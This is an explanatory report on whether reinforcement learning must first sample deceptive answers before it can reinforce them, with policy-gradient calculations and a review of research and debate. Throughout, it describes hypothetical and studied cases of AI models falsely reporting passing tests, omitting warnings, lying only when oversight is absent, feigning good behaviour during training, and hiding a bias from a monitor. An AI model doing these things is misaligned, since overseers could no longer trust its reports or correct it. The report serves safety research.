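# Whether reinforcement learning must first sample deceptive strategies before it can reinforce them

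## On-policy training and the argument that deception must be sampled first

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models use it late in training. By then the model has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and developers have usually tuned it on examples of good answers. The model's pretrained prior is how likely it is to produce each possible behaviour after these earlier stages.

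Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, and an answer may score well because it fooled whoever gave the score. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in a position paper that future AI systems with abilities beyond the human level could learn to act deceptively to get higher reward if developers train them like today's most capable models. Some writers reply that a model must first try to mislead someone, because reinforcement can strengthen only what the model has already done. How convincing this reply is depends on the details of the training.

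### Prompt, rollouts, score, update

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write it π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the answer.

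For example, a training program might prompt a coding assistant to fix a bug in a repository, run the test and report what happened. The program samples several complete attempts from the policy, say eight. Each attempt, called a rollout, runs from the first file the assistant opens to the last line of its report. An evaluator then gives each rollout a number, the reward. The evaluator may be a human rater, a checking program, or a reward model, which is a second network that developers have trained to predict raters' judgements. In this example, the evaluator reads only the final report.

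The training program updates the model last. In one common scheme, it subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward to get that rollout's advantage. It then shifts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average rollouts become more probable in that context and those in below-average rollouts become less probable. Suppose the repair worked in three of the eight rollouts, and the assistant said so and scored 1 each time. In the other five, the test still failed, the assistant admitted it, and the evaluator gave it 0.2 for honesty. The average is 0.5, so the three successes have an advantage of +0.5 and the five honest failures have −0.3.

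If the assistant instead claims in one of the five failures that the test passed, the evaluator, who sees only the report, gives it 1. The average rises to 0.6. The false report gets an advantage of +0.4, the same as the three true reports of a pass, and the four remaining honest failures drop to −0.4. After the update, the assistant is a little more likely to claim a pass on a failed test and a little less likely to admit the failure. In the first version, no rollout contained a false report, so none received credit.

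What the training program is trying to raise is the average reward

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π(· | x),

where r(x, y) is the evaluator's score. The condition on y is what makes the training on-policy: the answers that count come from the model under training, or from a version of it a few updates old. Imitation works differently. There the developers supply finished transcripts, and a model can learn a phrase from them that it would hardly ever have produced by itself.

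The evaluator cannot see the test output, so a false claim of success looks just like a true one and scores higher than an honest admission of failure. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a very similar case, in which an agent installing software hides an error message, and an evaluator who optimistically interprets the clean log prefers that run to one with the error visible. The paper also proves that if the policy such an evaluator scores highest does not do the best work, it must inflate its apparent performance, sacrifice real performance to look good, or both. The proof does not establish whether training ever reaches that policy.

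If the evaluator sometimes scores the false report higher, then that report is an instance of a deceptive strategy, meaning a way of answering that earns reward by leaving the evaluator with a false belief. This definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji et al., 2025) likewise defines deception by its effects on the receiver's beliefs and actions and by its benefit to the sender, regardless of what, if anything, is going on in the sender's mind.

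### The argument in premises

With the loop in view, the reply to the worry comes out as follows.

1. On-policy training updates only on answers that the policy has sampled.
2. An update does not make an unsampled behaviour more likely.
3. The starting model never misleads its evaluator, or does so too rarely for a training run to sample it.
4. So training will not instil deception, unless something else introduces it.

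Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. Developers can make it false by mixing other people's transcripts into the training data, but then the training is no longer purely on-policy, and the transcripts count as the "something else" in the conclusion. A prompt that suggests cutting corners would also count.

In the coding example, premise 2 implies that training on seven or eight honest reports, however the evaluator scores them, does not raise the chance of a false report. This is not obvious, because probabilities must sum to one, so an update that makes honest admissions of failure less likely must make something else more likely. Together, premises 1 and 2 make up the exploration bottleneck, the claim that training cannot reinforce a behaviour until the policy has sampled it.

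The exploration bottleneck is a conditional claim. It supports a conclusion about an actual model only when combined with premise 3, a claim about the pretrained prior that people can check by measurement. Premise 3 is somewhat doubtful, because *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports deception in pretrained models on two of its tasks before any further reinforcement.

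Premise 3 describes the model at the start of training, but the conclusion is about the model thousands of updates later, when it is a different policy with different habits. The argument therefore needs premise 2 to hold at every update. If no update makes false reports more likely, a policy that starts without them stays without them. But even a small violation of premise 2 could matter if it were repeated. Suppose, as an invented example, that each update on honest reports raised the probability of a false one by 0.1% of its current value, too little for anyone to notice. Over 10,000 updates, that probability would grow by a factor of about 22,000, from one in a million to about one in fifty.

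### Turner's essay on reward

Much of this reasoning goes back to Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner criticized a habit he saw among AI researchers of assuming that a system trained on reward will come to pursue reward. One support for this assumption comes from convergence theorems, which give conditions under which a learning algorithm is certain to reach the best possible policy for a given reward.

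Turner illustrates this with value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate for every state of the world and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If there is an enormously rewarding drug on the far side of the world, then after enough passes the best-looking move is to set out and get it. Value iteration is guaranteed to find this plan because its table covers every state. A learner that has to act to find out what happens gets a comparable guarantee only if it keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner argues that no real agent does this, and one that did would soon try something fatal. He therefore says the theorems "don't apply even a little" to real agents, which won't get hooked on the drug if they never try it.

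A language model can't try everything during training because there are too many possible texts. Danger isn't the limit, since a false sentence in a training sandbox does no harm to the model that writes it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 possible reports of 200 tokens, and a training run samples a vanishing fraction of them. That fraction could still include many false test reports, because "the test passed" can be worded in countless ways and any of them would do. Turner's observation therefore removes the guarantee that training will find the deceptive answer, but a guarantee that training will miss it would have to come from premise 3.

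The clearest statements of the bottleneck are in the comments under Turner's essay. Wei Dai had suggested that a model might become a reward-seeker if it grew curious about a number that tracks its behaviour and wondered whether raising that number would be a good idea, and training then nudged it towards answering yes. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had fed into the essay, objected that the algorithm is not that clever. If the model never explores in the direction of "yes", there is no gradient (no push on the parameters) in that direction. Oliver Sourbut, offering a guess at what Pope meant, wrote more carefully that an action the model has never tried cannot receive reinforcement, except as a side effect of generalisation, the tendency of a network to apply what it learned from one case to similar ones. This side effect is an exception to premise 2. Sourbut added that half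 the point of reinforcement learning algorithms is to explore enough.

Matthew Gray, who writes as Vaniver, agreed that reinforcement learning must sample actions in the outside world before it can reinforce them, but he didn't think this was true of dispositions. He argued that if some of the model's parameters govern how hard it pursues reward, an update can change those parameters even if the model has never tried a particular deceptive strategy.

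Turner was asking about "reward optimizers", agents that reliably choose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, a category that only partly overlaps with deception. A coding assistant could habitually lie about test results without being a reward optimizer, since it might just have learned to write cheerful reports. Turner did not claim that rewarding lies is harmless. When Richard Ngo commented that rewarding agents for lying to us tends to produce less honest agents, Turner agreed with the common-sense advice not to reward obviously bad behaviour.

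A commenter in the same discussion does consider deception of an evaluator, in a short story that Turner lightly edited and approved. In the story, an agent receives a reward of 1 for human approval and 0 otherwise. Its honest habits earn approval first and grow strong. Later it becomes able to see that tricking the human would also earn approval, and that the reward would then turn it into a trickster, so it avoids anything close to trickery. Daniel Filan doubted this, arguing that a complicated environment would also reinforce trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this habit pushes towards manipulation. The story assumes more than the exploration bottleneck does, because its agent has some understanding of its own training and avoids deception on purpose, whereas premises 1 to 3 would apply equally to a model with no foresight.

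In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from scored attempts and do not plan ahead with a model of the environment. The two he names, REINFORCE and PPO, are the kind of algorithm the coding example describes, so the restriction barely weakens the argument here. He also mentions in passing in the essay that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had not yet tried to analyse. This weakens the argument more, because premise 3 is a claim about those computations. He has since corrected parts of the essay, though writers on AI alignment were still citing it in July 2026.

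Paul Christiano's objection in the comments applies almost unchanged to deception. He argued that incomplete exploration will teach a model to care about the task instead of the reward only if the two agree perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. To explain why, Lukas Finnveden distinguished a case where reward and task diverge only in some remote situation, such as the agent seizing control of its own reward, from one where the agent can nearly always do slightly better by working out what will please the rater. The coding assistant seems closer to the second case. Outright lies about failed tests may be rare, but reports that leave out a warning or describe a partial repair as complete are common, and each would get a slightly higher reward from an evaluator who sees only the report.

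### Impossible, or too rare to matter

The claim that training cannot reinforce what the model has not sampled can mean two things.

On the strict reading, training cannot reinforce a behaviour that was never sampled. This requires premise 2 to hold without exception, so a single proven case of an update that raises the probability of an unsampled false report is enough to refute it. Drawing a conclusion about a particular training run also requires the strong form of premise 3, under which the policy produced no misleading answer at all. That is hard to establish before training, because a language model ordinarily gives some probability to almost any string of tokens. It is also hard to establish afterwards, because a person or program that can see the test output would have to check every rollout for false reports. The evaluator cannot do this because it cannot tell a false report from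 a true one.

On the practical reading, the model may mislead now and then, but too rarely for it to matter. The argument then depends mostly on premise 3, which becomes a question of quantity. If each rollout has a probability p of containing a false report, the chance of at least one in N rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At one in a million, a run of 100,000 rollouts has about a 10 per cent chance of producing one, and a run of ten million is almost certain to. Whether false reports are too rare to matter therefore depends on the length of the run. A single one may not change much, since one update moves the parameters only slightly, but each one the evaluator rewards is likely to make the next come sooner. Premise 2 needs to hold only roughly, as long as the leak stays small over the whole run.

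Evidence against one reading can therefore leave the other intact. A proof that updates shift some probability onto unsampled answers would refute the strict reading, but the practical one could survive if the shift were tiny. A measurement showing that a model misreports failed tests 1 per cent of the time would refute the practical reading but not the strict one. At that rate, about one in thirteen groups of eight rollouts contains a false report that the evaluator could reward, so the strict reading no longer protects anyone, even if it is true.

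## What a policy-gradient update does to answers that were not sampled

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about how an update works, and they are easiest to check in a model so simple that its answers have nothing in common. Suppose the model stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for every possible answer to a prompt. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

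An answer's probability depends on how its logit compares with those of the other answers. A real language model computes logits for tokens, not whole answers, and uses the same weights for all of them, so an update on one answer can also change the token logits of similar answers. The case for an exploration bottleneck is strongest when this transfer is ignored.

### Probability times advantage

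REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, estimates how to change the parameters from N sampled answers y_1 to y_N:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ_k A(y_k) ∇ log π(y_k | x)

∇ log π(y_k | x) is the direction in which the log-probability of y_k grows fastest. The term for y_k moves the parameters in that direction if the answer's advantage, A(y_k), is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Unsampled answers have no term in the sum, as premise 1 requires.

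With a softmax, the derivative of log π_a with respect to logit z_i is 1 − π_i if i is the sampled answer a, and −π_i otherwise. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the resulting update for a single sampled answer with advantage A and learning rate η. The sampled answer's logit changes by ηA(1 − π_a) and every other logit z_i changes by −ηAπ_i, so the changes sum to zero.

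To get the expected change, average over everything the policy might produce. Answer i turns up with probability π_i and then moves its own logit by ηA_i(1 − π_i). Any other answer j turns up with probability π_j and moves logit i by −ηA_jπ_i. The total is

E[Δz_i] = η π_i (A_i − Σ_j π_j A_j) = η π_i A_i,

because advantages measured from the mean reward average to zero. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves the same identity in a few lines. The expected push on an answer is its probability times its advantage, so a rare answer gets very little however well it would score.

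### Three reports on a failed test

Take the coding assistant at the moment when the test has failed and it has to report. Suppose that only three reports exist: a full admission that explains what it tried, a curt admission, and a false claim that the test passed. The mean reward is 0.899 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1.0 = 0.5904. With a learning rate of 1, the expected update looks like this:

| Report | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Expected logit change | Relative change in probability |
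|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full admission | 0.899 | 0.6 | +0.0096 | +0.0086 | +0.2% |
| Curt admission | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.0904 | −0.0090 | −1.6% |
| False claim | 0.001 | 1.0 | +0.4096 | +0.0004 | −0.6% |

The false claim has by far the largest advantage, but its logit rises only about a twentieth as much as the full admission's. Its probability falls at first because the full admission's logit rises faster.

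The false claim's probability falls only temporarily. As the curt admission becomes rare, nearly every report is a full admission, so the average reward settles near 0.6 and the full admission's advantage shrinks to almost zero. The false claim's advantage stays near 0.4. Under repeated expected updates, the false claim's probability falls to about 0.00027 after some 2,700 updates, then rises, very slowly at first, and reaches one half after about 10,500 updates.

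Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, simulated a similar case with three actions and two draws per step. The probability of the rare, highest-reward action barely changed while a common good action displaced a bad one, and rose only afterwards. The paper addresses a dispute about mathematical reasoning, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on why an answer scores well. In the three-report example, stopping during the first phase would leave the assistant slightly more honest than when it started, but in a run of 12,000 updates that phase is only a delay.

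### How an unsampled answer moves

These averages include the rare draws of the false claim, but Premise 2 is about updates in which the false claim isn't sampled. Suppose the program draws one full admission, and the evaluator scores it 0.1 below the baseline. The full admission's logit drops by 0.0101, the curt admission's rises by 0.01 and the false claim's rises by 0.0001. After the softmax, the false claim is 0.8% more probable than before, although the program did not sample it. Premise 2 is therefore false as literally stated, even in a model whose answers share no parameters.

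But an unsampled answer doesn't always gain when training penalizes another one. If the program samples the curt admission instead and the evaluator scores it 0.1 below the baseline, the false claim becomes about 7% less probable. Its logit still rises by 0.0001, but the full admission's logit rises by 0.09, so the full admission gains more probability than the curt admission loses. In general, an unsampled answer gains from another's penalty only if their combined probability exceeds Σ_j π_j², which is 0.82 here. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result: when a policy concentrates on a few dominant answers and training penalizes one of them, most of the probability it loses goes to the other dominant answers. A harsher penalty doesn't help the rare answers either, since according to *Surprising Success, Repeated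 Failure* (2026), it leaves the distribution over the alternatives at least as concentrated as a milder one does.

This limits how much probability a rare answer can gain when other answers lose it. If training drove the full admission to zero and left the curt admission alone, the false claim would end up with at most 0.001/0.101 of the probability, or about 1%.

The ceiling disappears if training penalises every admission of failure, as in the earlier coding example, where each one got an advantage of −0.3. But the false claim's percentage gain from each penalty is then proportional to its own probability. If it starts at one in a thousand, each penalised admission makes it at most about 0.06% more probable. If it starts at one in a million, the percentage gain is a thousand times smaller. In both cases, the gains become noticeable only after about as many reports as it would take for the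 assistant to make the false claim once by chance. This exception refutes the strict reading of the argument but only slightly weakens the practical one.

An experiment on mathematics shows the same redistribution in real networks. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two open Qwen models on 7,500 problems and excluded every correct rollout from the updates, so training only penalised wrong answers. Correct answers still became more common. The smaller model solved 94.0% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt, against 93.9% after ordinary training on both right and wrong answers. The models did sample correct answers during training, even though the updates excluded them, and shared weights may account for part of the gain. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to probability moving to candidates that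 were already plausible under the model, and they describe the result as refining existing knowledge rather than adding new behaviour. A false test report might gain probability in the same way if it was already the model's most plausible alternative to an honest one.

When honest answers score well, the side effect on unsampled answers reverses. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a simplified update with positive rewards for right answers and negative ones for wrong answers. The update lowers the logits of all unsampled answers if rewards outweigh penalties in the batch, and raises them if penalties outweigh rewards. The effect shrinks as the number of rollouts per prompt grows. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) showed that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the probability of unsampled correct answers falls.

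The same can happen to a deceptive answer that earns no more than an honest one. Suppose that half of all rollouts get full marks, and that one in a thousand gets full marks by making a false claim. A formula derived by Plyusov and colleagues gives a 98.4% chance that a group of 16 rollouts produces an update but contains no false claim. Most of these updates make the honest answers that got full marks more likely and the false claim less likely. With 512 rollouts per prompt, the number Liu and colleagues used to broaden exploration, the chance drops to 60%. This effect protects a model only as long as the evaluator already gives honest work full marks.

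### Possible, but how often?

The strict reading has a second problem. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a softmax with finite logits gives every token a positive probability, so every finite answer that the generation rules permit also has a positive probability. Some sampling programs set the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero, but without such a cutoff, a language model's support includes every lie that can be written in its tokens.

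The important question is whether the policy will produce a misleading answer within a realistic number of samples. Wu and colleagues' concept of empirical support helps answer it. For a fixed number of samples n and a fixed sampling method, a question is in a model's empirical support if at least one of the model's n answers passes verification. Successes much rarer than one in n will usually not appear in the sample. Wu and colleagues developed the measure to test whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems. It also applies to deception if we replace the verified success with a misleading answer that the evaluator rewards.

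A clean audit before training therefore does not rule out false claims during training. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 samples without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still 0.00037, or about one in 2,700. If a developer draws 8,192 reports from a model before training and finds no false claims, the true rate could still be at that bound, and a run with two million rollouts would then contain about 750 false claims.

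With 256 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and 500 steps, training draws 2.05 million rollouts. A run of that size is not unusual, and Zhu and colleagues drew twice as many rollouts per step. If the probability of a rewarded deceptive answer stays fixed and the draws are independent, the expected number of such answers is the total number of rollouts times that probability. At one in 10,000, the expected number is about 205. At one in a million, it is about two, with an 87% chance of at least one. At one in ten million, the chance of at least one is only 19%, and the average wait for the first is about 2,400 steps, nearly five times the length of the run. Increasing the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 512 would raise that 19% to more than 99%.

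In the simple model, though, hits add up only if they fall on the same prompt, because each prompt has its own logits. The run visits each of the 7,500 training prompts about 17 times, and 205 hits would fall on fewer than 3% of them. In a real network, scattered hits could still produce a general habit of false reporting, but only if their effects transfer between prompts.

The wait also depends on whether each part of a strategy is rewarded separately. Suppose a thoroughly misleading report requires three moves: leaving out a warning, calling a partial repair complete, and citing a test that never ran. If the assistant makes each move independently in one report out of a hundred, it makes all three together in one out of a million. The run then offers about two chances to reinforce the full combination if only that combination raises the reward, but about 20,000 chances to reinforce each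 move if each one raises the reward a little by itself.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove something similar for a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning, trained only on successful attempts. Training reinforces a step if and only if success is more likely with that step than without it. If every correct step has this advantage, the number of updates needed grows with the square of the number of steps. Otherwise, learning can take exponential time. The result concerns correct reasoning, but it suggests that learning a deceptive strategy depends more on the smallest step that raises the chance of reward than on how rare the complete strategy is.

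### After the first hit

How much a single hit changes depends on how the training program computes advantages. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each rollout against the others from the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose that fifteen of sixteen rollouts are honest reports with equal rewards, and one misleading report earns δ more. The mean is δ/16 above the honest reward, so the misleading report is 15δ/16 above the mean. The standard deviation is √15 × δ/16. Dividing the misleading report's distance from the mean by the standard deviation cancels δ and gives a normalized advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Each honest report has a normalized advantage of about −0.26.

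The advantage is therefore the same whether the evaluator slightly prefers the misleading report or gives it full marks. If δ is 0.01, subtracting the mean alone would give an advantage of 0.009, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes it about 400 times larger. The formula in Plyusov and colleagues adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so in practice the amplification fades once the gap is about as small as that constant.

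In the model with separate logits and a learning rate of 1, a hit of this kind raises the odds of the misleading report by about 60% if the other fifteen reports are identical. Nineteen such hits would raise its probability from one in 10,000 to roughly one half. The learning rate is arbitrary, and a smaller one would require more hits. PPO and GRPO also usually clip updates, so a rollout stops pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by a set fraction since the rollout was sampled. With a limit of 20%, and one token separating the honest report from the misleading one, the same increase would take nearly fifty hits.

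When all the rollouts in a GRPO group score the same, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. If the assistant cannot fix a bug, and the evaluator gives 0 for an admitted failure and 1 for a reported pass, a group of honest reports produces no update. Honest reports lowered the probability of the false claim in the three-report example, but here that probability stays the same until the program samples a false claim, which then gets an advantage of 3.9. Some training programs, including the one Liu and colleagues used, drop groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail. On an impossible task with this evaluator, every remaining group would contain a lie.

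Other ways of normalising rewards give a smaller advantage to the first misleading answer sampled. Liu and colleagues subtract the mean of each group but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a misleading report that scores 0.01 above fifteen equal ones gets an advantage of about 0.04, instead of the 3.9 it would get from dividing by the group's own standard deviation. The effect of an evaluator's preference for misleading answers then grows with the size of that preference.

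### Training data from elsewhere

The analysis above assumes that the model being trained writes the answers. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the answers and raise their probability directly. The equations are almost the same, and Yao and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as a reweighted form of supervised fine-tuning, but in supervised fine-tuning the expected change in an answer's logit is not multiplied by π_i, the model's probability of sampling that answer. Demonstrating an answer raises its logit by η(1 − π_i), which is largest for answers the model would almost never write. In the three-report example, one demonstration of the false claim raises its logit by 0.999, about 2,400 times the expected change from one on-policy draw.

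Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, similarly avoids the wait. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the same model on 749 software tasks. One copy, the teacher, had a record of earlier attempts in its prompt, and the other learned to reproduce the teacher's decisions without seeing the record. The untrained model solved 5.3% of the tasks, and the trained copy solved 51.4%. Reinforcement learning with PPO reached at most 17.7%, with more than nine times as many attempts. The model had gathered the experience itself, but with the record in its prompt it could try out what it had learned before any update made that behaviour likely. If such a record showed that evaluators rewarded misleading reports, the same procedure could presumably pass on that lesson too.

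Imitation does not always work, however. When Gou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the raw transcripts of its attempts, it solved only 8.0% of the tasks. A few deceptive transcripts in a training set would not necessarily make a model deceptive, even though training on each one strongly raises the probability of its own text.

With fixed preference pairs, raters have compared two answers before training, often answers that another model wrote. If they preferred the misleading one, training can make it more probable, however rarely the current policy would produce it. Rejected answers also affect the policy. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) studied training on a fixed set of a teacher's good and bad solutions and found that tokens to which the model already gave low probability tended to lose the most probability. Similarly, in the three-report model, penalizing the false claim with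 an advantage of −0.1 also makes the curt admission about 7% less probable, because probability shifts from both to the full admission. On-policy training would sample that false claim in about one report out of a thousand, whereas training on a fixed dataset that contains it applies the penalty on every pass.

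## What has to be sampled: a text, a tactic or a motive

The calculations so far treat the false claim as one answer with one probability. But a real model can word a false claim in many ways, so estimating the probability of a false report requires deciding which outputs count as the same strategy. How severe the exploration bottleneck looks depends heavily on that decision.

### Four grains

The most specific thing that might have to be sampled is the exact text. If a model typically gives each token of a 200-token report a probability of 0.6, the whole report has a probability below 10^-44, and a run of two million rollouts will practically never sample it twice. Only very short answers repeat. Almost every honest report is new as well, so if an update helped only the exact text it came from, reinforcement learning could not teach a model even to fix bugs. It can do so because updates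 carry over to similar reports.

A tactic, such as leaving out a failure, is a coarser unit than a text. Every summary leaves something out, and a model that has written a few thousand of them has almost certainly omitted something its reader needed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that a speaker can deceive by omission without saying anything false. How often models do this before reinforcement learning has to be measured, but it is implausible that they never do. Premise 3 is therefore false for tactics, and the bottleneck offers very little protection.

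A deceptive plan misleads a particular evaluator over several steps. For example, the assistant skips a failing test, writes a log of a run that never happened, cites the log in its report and repeats the story when questioned. The earlier figure of one in a million for three misleading moves assumed that the moves were independent, but each one becomes part of the text the model continues and so affects what comes next. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be in a harmless guessing game. After sampling had picked one of ten options and the choice was in the record, the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of cases. If the first misleading move still appears in one report in 100, but the second and third each follow the previous one half the time, the whole sequence appears in one report in 400. This can happen even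 if the assistant hadn't planned the sequence when it made the first move.

The motive is the coarsest of the three levels, and here it is to answer in a way that will be believed. Nobody can count a motive by reading transcripts, because it isn't a stretch of output. An assistant with this motive would tell the truth most of the time, since true reports are usually the easiest to believe. A search for false statements could therefore find none even if the motive had been present in every rollout.

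### Deception by effect and by intent

So far, this report has defined deception by its effect, counting an answer as deceptive if it earns reward through a false belief. Philosophers usually also require that the deceiver intend the false belief. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts their criticism that the old definition, "to cause to believe what is false", includes people who mislead by mistake. Researchers on language models also disagree about whether to require intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, whereas *The Secret Agenda* (2025) uses only observable behaviour, to avoid assuming that models have beliefs.

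Deception by intent means giving a misleading answer because of its effect on someone's beliefs, and it need not involve anything conscious. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot choose not to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe, and would play differently against someone who couldn't be fooled.

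Suppose the coding assistant misreads a log, reports that the repair worked and gets full marks. The report is deceptive by effect, at least on the definition used here. The formal definition in *AI Deception* would exclude it, because it requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's, and here the assistant and the evaluator share the same false belief. The scoring rule in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) also excludes ordinary errors. The first rewarded sample is therefore an honest mistake, made without intent to deceive. If the assistant misreads 2% of logs in each direction, mistaking a failure for a pass earns more reward than an accurate report would, and mistaking a pass for a failure earns less. Training removes the second kind of error and keeps the first, so errors that were initially balanced end up in the assistant's favour.

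A dropped caveat is harder to classify. Suppose raters prefer short reports, and the assistant's shorter reports tend to omit the warning about an untested module. The first rewarded sample is then an ordinary concise report. If the rater would have given it the same score after learning of the warning, the report was rewarded for its brevity, and the rater's false belief that the module was tested is a by-product. If the score would have dropped, the false belief contributed to the reward, and the report is deceptive by effect. In either case, the model need not intend to deceive, since it may only have learned to stop writing sooner.

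An assistant's report that "all 14 tests passed", when it ran none, is deceptive by effect, but you can't tell from the sentence alone whether the assistant intended to deceive. Write-ups of finished repairs often end with a line about passing tests, so a model may add one because it fits. Chance can also produce a false report. Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, factual records such as equipment logs and asked yes-or-no questions about them. In most cases the sampling settings ruled out the false answer. Where they didn't, about one sampled response in five was false, and false responses occurred even when the model had given the true answer the higher probability. Shkolnikov argues that a false output does not show a preference for falsehood. This hardly matters for training, because the evaluator scores the sampled answer and the update strengthens it even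 if the model had ranked it second.

The last case is a model that has aims of its own and behaves well throughout training so that its developers will trust it. Such a model intends to deceive by definition, but its first rewarded sample would be an ordinary good answer, perhaps without a single false sentence. Unlike the misread log, the dropped caveat and the invented result, this pretence requires intent from the start, and it is also the case in which reading the sample would not reveal that intent. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper that describes this scenario, made a related point in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote that the paper's account of deception makes sense only if training reinforces an existing model that already understands the training process.

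So a developer who finds no misleading answers in a sample has some evidence about fabricated results and almost none about pretence.

### Whether an accident is enough to start

If deception is defined by its effect, reinforcement can begin with reports that mislead by accident. An evaluator who cannot tell whether the model read a log correctly will reward misreadings along with correct readings, and the model will more often report success after repairs that may not have worked. Premise 3 would then have to rule out mistakes as well as lies, but every model makes mistakes.

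Smith and colleagues discuss a trained model that may have arrived at deception this way. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train it to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. They had biased the data so that favouring certain nationalities earned reward, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The trained model began describing disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and the monitor did not catch the bias. The model may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may just have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but they say finding out would take further investigation. If they are right, the first rewarded sample could have been just a slightly harsher summary.

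The reply is that rewarding an accident strengthens a habit, not a plan to deceive. An assistant that habitually reports good news would keep claiming that tests passed even after the evaluator started reading the test output, just as the dog might keep whining after its owner stopped being fooled. Developers can catch such a habit by checking, and then train it away. Smith and colleagues make the same point about flattery, which they think developers can measure and reduce by ordinary means, whereas a model that deceives strategically might work against the measurement. People who make this reply accept that accidents can lead to misleading reports, and deny only that they lead to strategic deception, which they consider more dangerous.

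Reinforcement learning can teach an assistant to lie selectively if oversight varies. Suppose the evaluator sees the test output in half the episodes, and the prompt says which. A false claim that the tests passed scores 1 if the output is hidden and 0 if it is visible, while honestly admitting failure always scores 0.6. Always claiming a pass averages 0.5, which is worse than honesty, but claiming a pass only when the output is hidden averages 0.8. Training can reach this selective policy without sampling a rollout that contains a plan. It only needs accidental false claims under both conditions, so that it can reward the ones the evaluator couldn't check and penalise the rest. The result at least resembles deception by intent, because whether the assistant lies now depends on what the evaluator can know. But the assistant may have learned only a separate response to each of two familiar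 prompts, in which case the policy would fail with an unfamiliar kind of evaluator.

To tell a habit from a plan, an experimenter can change only what the recipient knows. Shkolnikov did this with an automated stock trader that has acted on an insider tip and must report to its manager, Amy. In one version of the prompt, Amy knows nothing about the origin of the trade, and in the other she has already heard about the tip. When Amy didn't know, the preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, although the denial brought no financial gain. These models already respond to some extent to whether a denial could mislead. But the effect was 59 and 25 points when the question was framed positively and only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively, and a settled plan to hide the tip from Amy should not depend so heavily on how she asks.

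That experiment measured finished models, so it cannot show how rewarding accidents changes a model. A direct test would train two copies of one model. The first would train with an evaluator who reads only the report and believes it. The second would train under an openly announced rule that any report containing "the test passed" gets full marks, so nobody would be misled. Both would be rewarded equally often for the same sentences. The experimenter would then give both copies new evaluators, some of whom could check the claims in ways that never came up in training. If rewarded accidents produce only a habit, the two copies should claim passes about equally often, whoever is reading. If they produce something closer to a plan, the first copy should claim passes less often when the evaluator can check, and it might also find new ways to hide a failure.

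That result would still need careful interpretation, because a model told that its evaluator cannot see the log might treat the statement as true, as fiction or as an instruction to play a part. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, Gemini maintained this so persistently that they suspected the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. Asking a model for its reasons afterwards would not help much. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, the models' explanations fit whichever choice happened to be sampled.

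### Turner's correction of November 2022

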